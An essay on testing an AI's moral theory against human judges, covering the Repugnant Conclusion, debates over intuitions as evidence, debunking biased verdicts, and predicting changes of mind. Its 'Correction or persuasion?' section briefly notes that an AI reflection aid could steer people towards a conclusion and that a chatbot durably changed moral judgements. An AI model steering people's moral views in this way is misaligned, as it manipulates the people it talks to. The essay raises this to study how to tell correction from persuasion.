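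## Can a theory be confirmed if it says our considered verdicts are mistaken?

In a held-out test, a theory loses a point whenever it disagrees with the judges, even if the judges are wrong. With Kant's neighbours as judges in the 1790s, a theory that condemned the subordination of wives would have lost a point on every case about marriage. People might want an AI's moral theory mainly for corrections like this, but the test would count each one as a failure.

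### The Repugnant Conclusion

Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, however many people share it. Here are two possible populations, with invented numbers. A life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| Population | People | Well-being of each | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion |
| Z | 2,000 billion | 1 | 2,000 billion |

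Suppose everyone in population A has an excellent life, and everyone in a much larger population Z has a life barely worth living. Total utilitarianism ranks Z higher if its total wellbeing is twice as large. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in 1984 and found it very hard to accept. Many philosophers took it as a refutation of total utilitarianism and spent decades looking for a theory that avoids it.

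One alternative, ranking outcomes by average well-being, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies that adding a few people who live in agony can be better than adding many whose lives are good but below average. Philosophers later proved that no theory can satisfy all the principles on certain short lists, even though each principle seems hard to deny. Several of these lists include avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

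In 2021, 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. They agreed that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They did not agree that the conclusion is true, and they spoke only for themselves. But anyone who accepts the statement can treat the conclusion as at most a reason against total utilitarianism, not a refutation of it.

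### Do ethicists count intuitions against a theory?

This history seems to show philosophers using an intuition as evidence and later giving it less weight. Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, denies that they use intuitions as evidence at all. He accepts that their arguments often start from claims that happen to be intuitive, but says they don't treat a claim's seeming true as a reason to believe it. If he is right, a theory that implies our considered verdicts are mistaken still needs good arguments, but the mere fact that its verdicts seem wrong doesn't count against it.

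Herok's best evidence is how Thomson handled disagreement. She asked her friends about a bystander who can turn the trolley only by using a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. They thought the bystander could use it without permission, which she had not found obvious. She accepted their verdict because a right to a nail file is trivial, without asking whose intuition was stronger or more common. She later decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley at all, because nobody had managed to justify turning it. Herok compares an intuition to a detective's hunch, which can guide the search for fingerprints but is worthless in court.

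Nevin Climenhaga argued that if intuitions are not evidence, it is a strange coincidence that respected theories fit them so well. Herok answers that philosophers look mainly for reasons behind the claims they find intuitive, so they end up defending those claims.

He is probably right that "it seems wrong to me" rarely counts as a complete argument, but "never" is too strong. Kamm gave up her Principle of Permissible Harm because of Tractor Case II, a case she had invented herself. She therefore couldn't assume that readers already accepted her verdict, and she trusted it before she had a principle to justify it. *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* makes a similar point about the theory of knowledge, where philosophers expect a theory to stay close to their verdicts about cases, whatever arguments first accompanied them.

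The debate over the Repugnant Conclusion also counts against Herok. He reasons that if philosophers treated intuitions as evidence, anyone who defended a counterintuitive view would have to explain why the intuition against it should not count. He says that Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian who believes in a duty to create happy people, never does this. But Tännsjö signed the 2021 statement urging philosophers not to treat one counterintuitive implication as decisive, which would have had little point if nobody had been doing so.

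### Overruling a verdict on the strength of a good record

A theory that matches many firm verdicts might be credible enough to justify rejecting a few weak ones. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, defends this possibility for the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but most philosophers would say that she doesn't know it, and they think cases like this refute the theory. Weatherson notes that they are slower to reject theories in ethics, where few people think one case in which utilitarianism seems to give the wrong answer is enough to refute it.

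He would judge a theory by four things: how many intuitions it violates and how strong they are, whether it has unacceptable theoretical consequences, whether its categories matter for other purposes, and how simple it is. A theory can do badly on intuitions and still be the best overall, especially if it can explain why the mistaken intuitions seemed right. But it can't contradict nearly all our intuitions. For example, nobody should believe the theory that everybody knows every truth, even though it is very simple.

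Weatherson compares such corrections to reclassifying whales. People once counted whales as fish because they live in water, but they could have discovered the mistake without learning anything new about whales, by finding out what most other fish have in common. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines his defence of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief and still rejects it. The comparison is also harder to apply to ethics. A biologist can show that a new category is better because it helps predict anatomy, but it is less clear what would make a revised category of wrong acts better than the old one.

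In his doctoral dissertation, *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, Makin (2012) argues that matching most of our moral verdicts gives a principle no authority over the rest. In his example, the rule "do whatever opens the most doors" turns out to match nine-tenths of our moral judgements, but nobody would give up the other tenth because of it.

Makin also thinks it is a mistake to look for evidence in ethics. Paw prints are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they aren't the reason why it is there. In contrast, the hurt that a story would cause Jones can be the reason why telling it to her would be wrong. Someone who changes a verdict because a principle has succeeded in other cases has not seen any such reason. Makin compares her to a person who forces a laugh because a theory of humour says the joke is funny.

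This is a good objection to claiming that we *understand* why an act is wrong when all we have is a principle that has predicted our verdicts well. It is a less convincing objection to giving the principle any weight. If the rule about doors kept predicting our verdicts on new cases, we would suspect that opening doors was connected to something that matters, and we would look for it. If the rule then implied a surprising verdict, we would have at least a reason to think again.

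The weight it deserves depends on whether the record carries over to the disputed case. Suppose a theory and the judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely at the start.

| How often the theory is right about such cases | How often the judges are right | Chance that the theory is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 86% |
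| 70% | 60% | 61% |
| 90% | 95% | 32% |

The first row assumes that a theory with a 90 per cent record on firm verdicts does just as well on disputed ones. If it is equally likely to do no better than a coin toss on the disputed ones, we should use 70 per cent instead, and most of its advantage disappears. For example, total utilitarianism may match our verdicts about relieving pain, but that is weak evidence that it ranks populations of trillions correctly.

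Firm verdicts can also be wrong. As Weatherson points out, slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years. If a theory could gain initial support only by matching slaveholders' most confident verdicts, it would have had to imply that slavery was acceptable.

### Distrusting some verdicts

Another approach is to find out which verdicts deserve less trust. The philosopher Peter Singer imagines a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to walk past to keep one's clothes clean, but few think it seriously wrong to spend money on luxuries that could save a starving child far away. Singer attributes the difference partly to distance, which he thinks is morally irrelevant, and concludes that people should give far more than they do.

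Huemer (2008) points out in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that Singer also relies on an intuition, that distance doesn't matter. A sceptic could say that we have three conflicting intuitions, about the pond, the starving child and distance, and that Singer has simply chosen which to drop. His choice isn't obviously the most plausible, because it seems to require people to give away nearly everything they have.

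Huemer thinks there is a principled way to choose which intuitions to discount. He would distrust those that are peculiar to one culture, that favour the person who has them, or that would have helped our ancestors reproduce. If evolution explains people's horror of incest, for example, that is a reason not to rely on the horror, but it is not evidence that incest is permissible. Discounting a verdict therefore only stops it from counting against a theory that contradicts it. The theory's claim that the verdict is mistaken still needs support from elsewhere.

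Huemer would look for it in large sets of intuitions that fit together, and he especially trusts formal intuitions, which don't approve or condemn anything. One is that if one outcome is better than a second, it must also be better than anything the second is better than. Another is that adding something valuable to an outcome, without making anything in it worse, makes the outcome better. Principles like these can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming total utilitarianism:

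| Population | People and their well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 100 |
| B | the same 10 billion at 101, and 1,990 billion more at 0.5 | about 1.0 |
| C | the same 2,000 billion people as in B, all at 1.1 | 1.1 |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the average and the total are both higher and everyone has an equal share. So C is better than A, although everyone in C has a life barely worth living. Critics can still deny that B is better than A, perhaps because they think B's inequality is bad in itself. But they have to reject a claim that looked plausible, and can't just point to how repugnant the conclusion is.

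Huemer uses a similar argument against the belief that it is wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another. Suppose one act lowers Ana's well-being by 1 unit and raises Ben's by 2, and another lowers Ben's by 1 and raises Ana's by 2. If the belief is true, each act seems wrong, yet doing both leaves Ana and Ben each better off by 1 unit. A defender of the belief can reply that neither act is wrong if the agent also does the other. Huemer does not settle the matter.

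The danger is that a theorist will distrust whatever intuitions her theory can't accommodate. Makin finds this problem in Thomson's later work on the trolley. Thomson explains most people's verdicts by the difference between killing and letting die, and treats that difference as morally important. But she explains their approval of turning the trolley by how bloodless it is, and treats that as a source of error. Both explanations could be accurate accounts of how people judge, so Makin asks what entitles Thomson to treat only one as a justification. Similarly, a utilitarian can blame evolution for people's refusal to push the man off the footbridge, and an egoist can blame it for their sympathy with strangers. Hanson's proposal to distrust intuitions with accidental origins also lets theorists choose which intuitions to dismiss.

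Suppose a theory matches 30 of 50 verdicts. Its defender discards 20 verdicts as biased, 18 of which contradict the theory, so it now matches 28 of the remaining 30. If her choice were unrelated to which verdicts the theory matched, we would expect only about 8 of the 20 to contradict it. But this doesn't prove that she cheated, because if the theory is true, a good method of detecting bias would also remove mostly verdicts that contradict it.

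Testers can avoid the problem by having people who have never seen the theory decide which verdicts look biased, before anyone compares the verdicts with the theory's predictions. They can also check whether a suspected source of bias causes errors on factual questions with known answers. If disgust makes people misjudge facts, for example, that is some reason to distrust moral verdicts that come from disgust.

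### Predicting that people will change their minds

An AI's theory could also predict that people will withdraw the verdicts it contradicts. Suppose 70 of 100 judges condemn an act that the theory permits, and its developers predict that fewer than 50 will still condemn it after learning certain facts. This is riskier than predicting agreement, which a theory can often do because it was fitted to what people already think. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's survey, only 14 per cent of answers changed sides within a week, so anyone who predicts a particular reversal will usually be wrong. The theory could also get the direction of change wrong. If the verdicts on ten cases were each equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten directions right by luck.

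However, the prediction relies on the assumption that more facts, time or argument will bring people closer to the truth. If the prediction fails, the developers can blame that assumption or say that people have not thought for long enough. The claim that everyone will agree eventually can never fail, so the developers should state in advance what the judges will learn, how long they will have, and how many will change their minds.

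Some changes are also easy to predict without a theory. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, because part of the first answer was chance. *Beyond Polarization (2026)*, an analysis of three large events at which people discussed political questions, found that participants' answers moved this way only modestly more than those of comparison groups. A theory that contradicts large majorities could get credit for predicting this drift. Testers therefore need a control group that answers twice without learning anything new, and the theory should predict which verdicts will stay the same.

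*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reported an early attempt to predict what people conclude after thinking. The questions were factual, not moral. Some asked people to compare quantities without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others asked whether a politician's statement was true, and people could search the web. For the quantities, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and could revise it again over three more minutes. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements.

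The table shows how well four methods predicted people's final probabilities. The numbers are average squared errors, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent every time | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| The best model, based on other answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The true answer, with complete confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| The average answer people give when a statement is true, or when it is false | 0.111 | 0.112 |

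Predicting that everyone would be certain of the truth was less accurate than always predicting 50 per cent, because people often remained unsure or wrong. Knowing the truth improved the researchers' predictions only when they allowed for this. Similarly, a true moral theory could predict people's verdicts badly if its developers expected everyone to accept it within a week. They should instead predict how far people will move towards it.

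Evans and colleagues considered their dataset a failure. People's quick and slow answers were too similar, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the models also learned little from the questions' wording. On its web page *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought, the research organisation that worked with them, lists the app that collected the data as discontinued. Ought connects the project to the larger aim of training fast AI systems to predict the judgements people would make with increasing amounts of help.

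Language models have since made it much easier to predict from an argument's wording whether it will persuade someone. *Change My View? (2026)* describes a way to forecast whether someone who posts an opinion online will change it. A model reads the post and a reply, then rates the chance of a change from 1 to 10. The researchers convert the rating into a probability, so that a 7 becomes 67 per cent, and compare it with whether the person changed their view. Researchers could score predictions about moral verdicts in the same way. But a forecaster also succeeds when it correctly predicts that a bad argument will persuade someone.

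### Correction or persuasion?

How much people change their minds doesn't show whether they were right to. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection (2026)* describes an experiment in which some people reflected on policy questions with an AI before a group discussion. By the end, their opinions had moved about as much as the control group's (0.73 compared with 0.79 on average), but more of the movement seems to have come before the discussion. The researchers did not treat this as good or bad in itself, because the AI could have helped people weigh other views or steered them towards a conclusion. Whether a change lasts doesn't show whether it was right either, since the chatbot that changed people's moral judgements had an even larger effect two weeks later.

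A more informative test is whether the opposite argument works equally well. Suppose testers give 100 judges the best case for permitting an act and another 100 the best case for forbidding it. If each argument persuades 30 people, the judges are probably accepting whichever argument they are given. If one persuades 30 and the other 5, the first argument may be better, although it may also be more flattering or convenient to believe.

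Reasons seem to make some difference. In *Beyond Polarization*, the support people voiced during discussion strongly predicted how opinions would change, especially when it came with good justifications. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people respond both to reasons and to what others in the room think.

Facts are a safer way to change verdicts than arguments, because people who reject the theory can check the facts. Someone who thinks domestic servants are content might change her verdict on learning that most leave as soon as they can. Testers can also see whether a changed verdict leads to changes in the right other cases. A judge who has understood why an act is wrong should condemn other acts that are wrong for the same reason, even if nobody has mentioned them, and should leave unrelated verdicts alone. Someone who is only going along with the theory, like Makin's person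 with the forced laugh, would find this harder.

The change of view among population ethicists does well on one of these tests, because critics of total utilitarianism can check the mathematical impossibility proofs for themselves. But the proofs show that every theory has to give up something plausible, which helps total utilitarianism no more than its rivals. The researchers also chose whether to sign the statement, so it doesn't show how opinion moved across the field. And the signatories agreed only that implying the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't refute a theory, whereas total utilitarianism implies that Z is better than A.

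A direct test could use students new to the subject. All of them would first compare A with C. Half would then study the argument that goes through B and the main objections to it, while the other half studied something unrelated. Total utilitarians should predict that many of those who study the argument will come to rank C above A. Their critics should predict that these students will instead reject one of the steps, most likely the claim that B is better than A.
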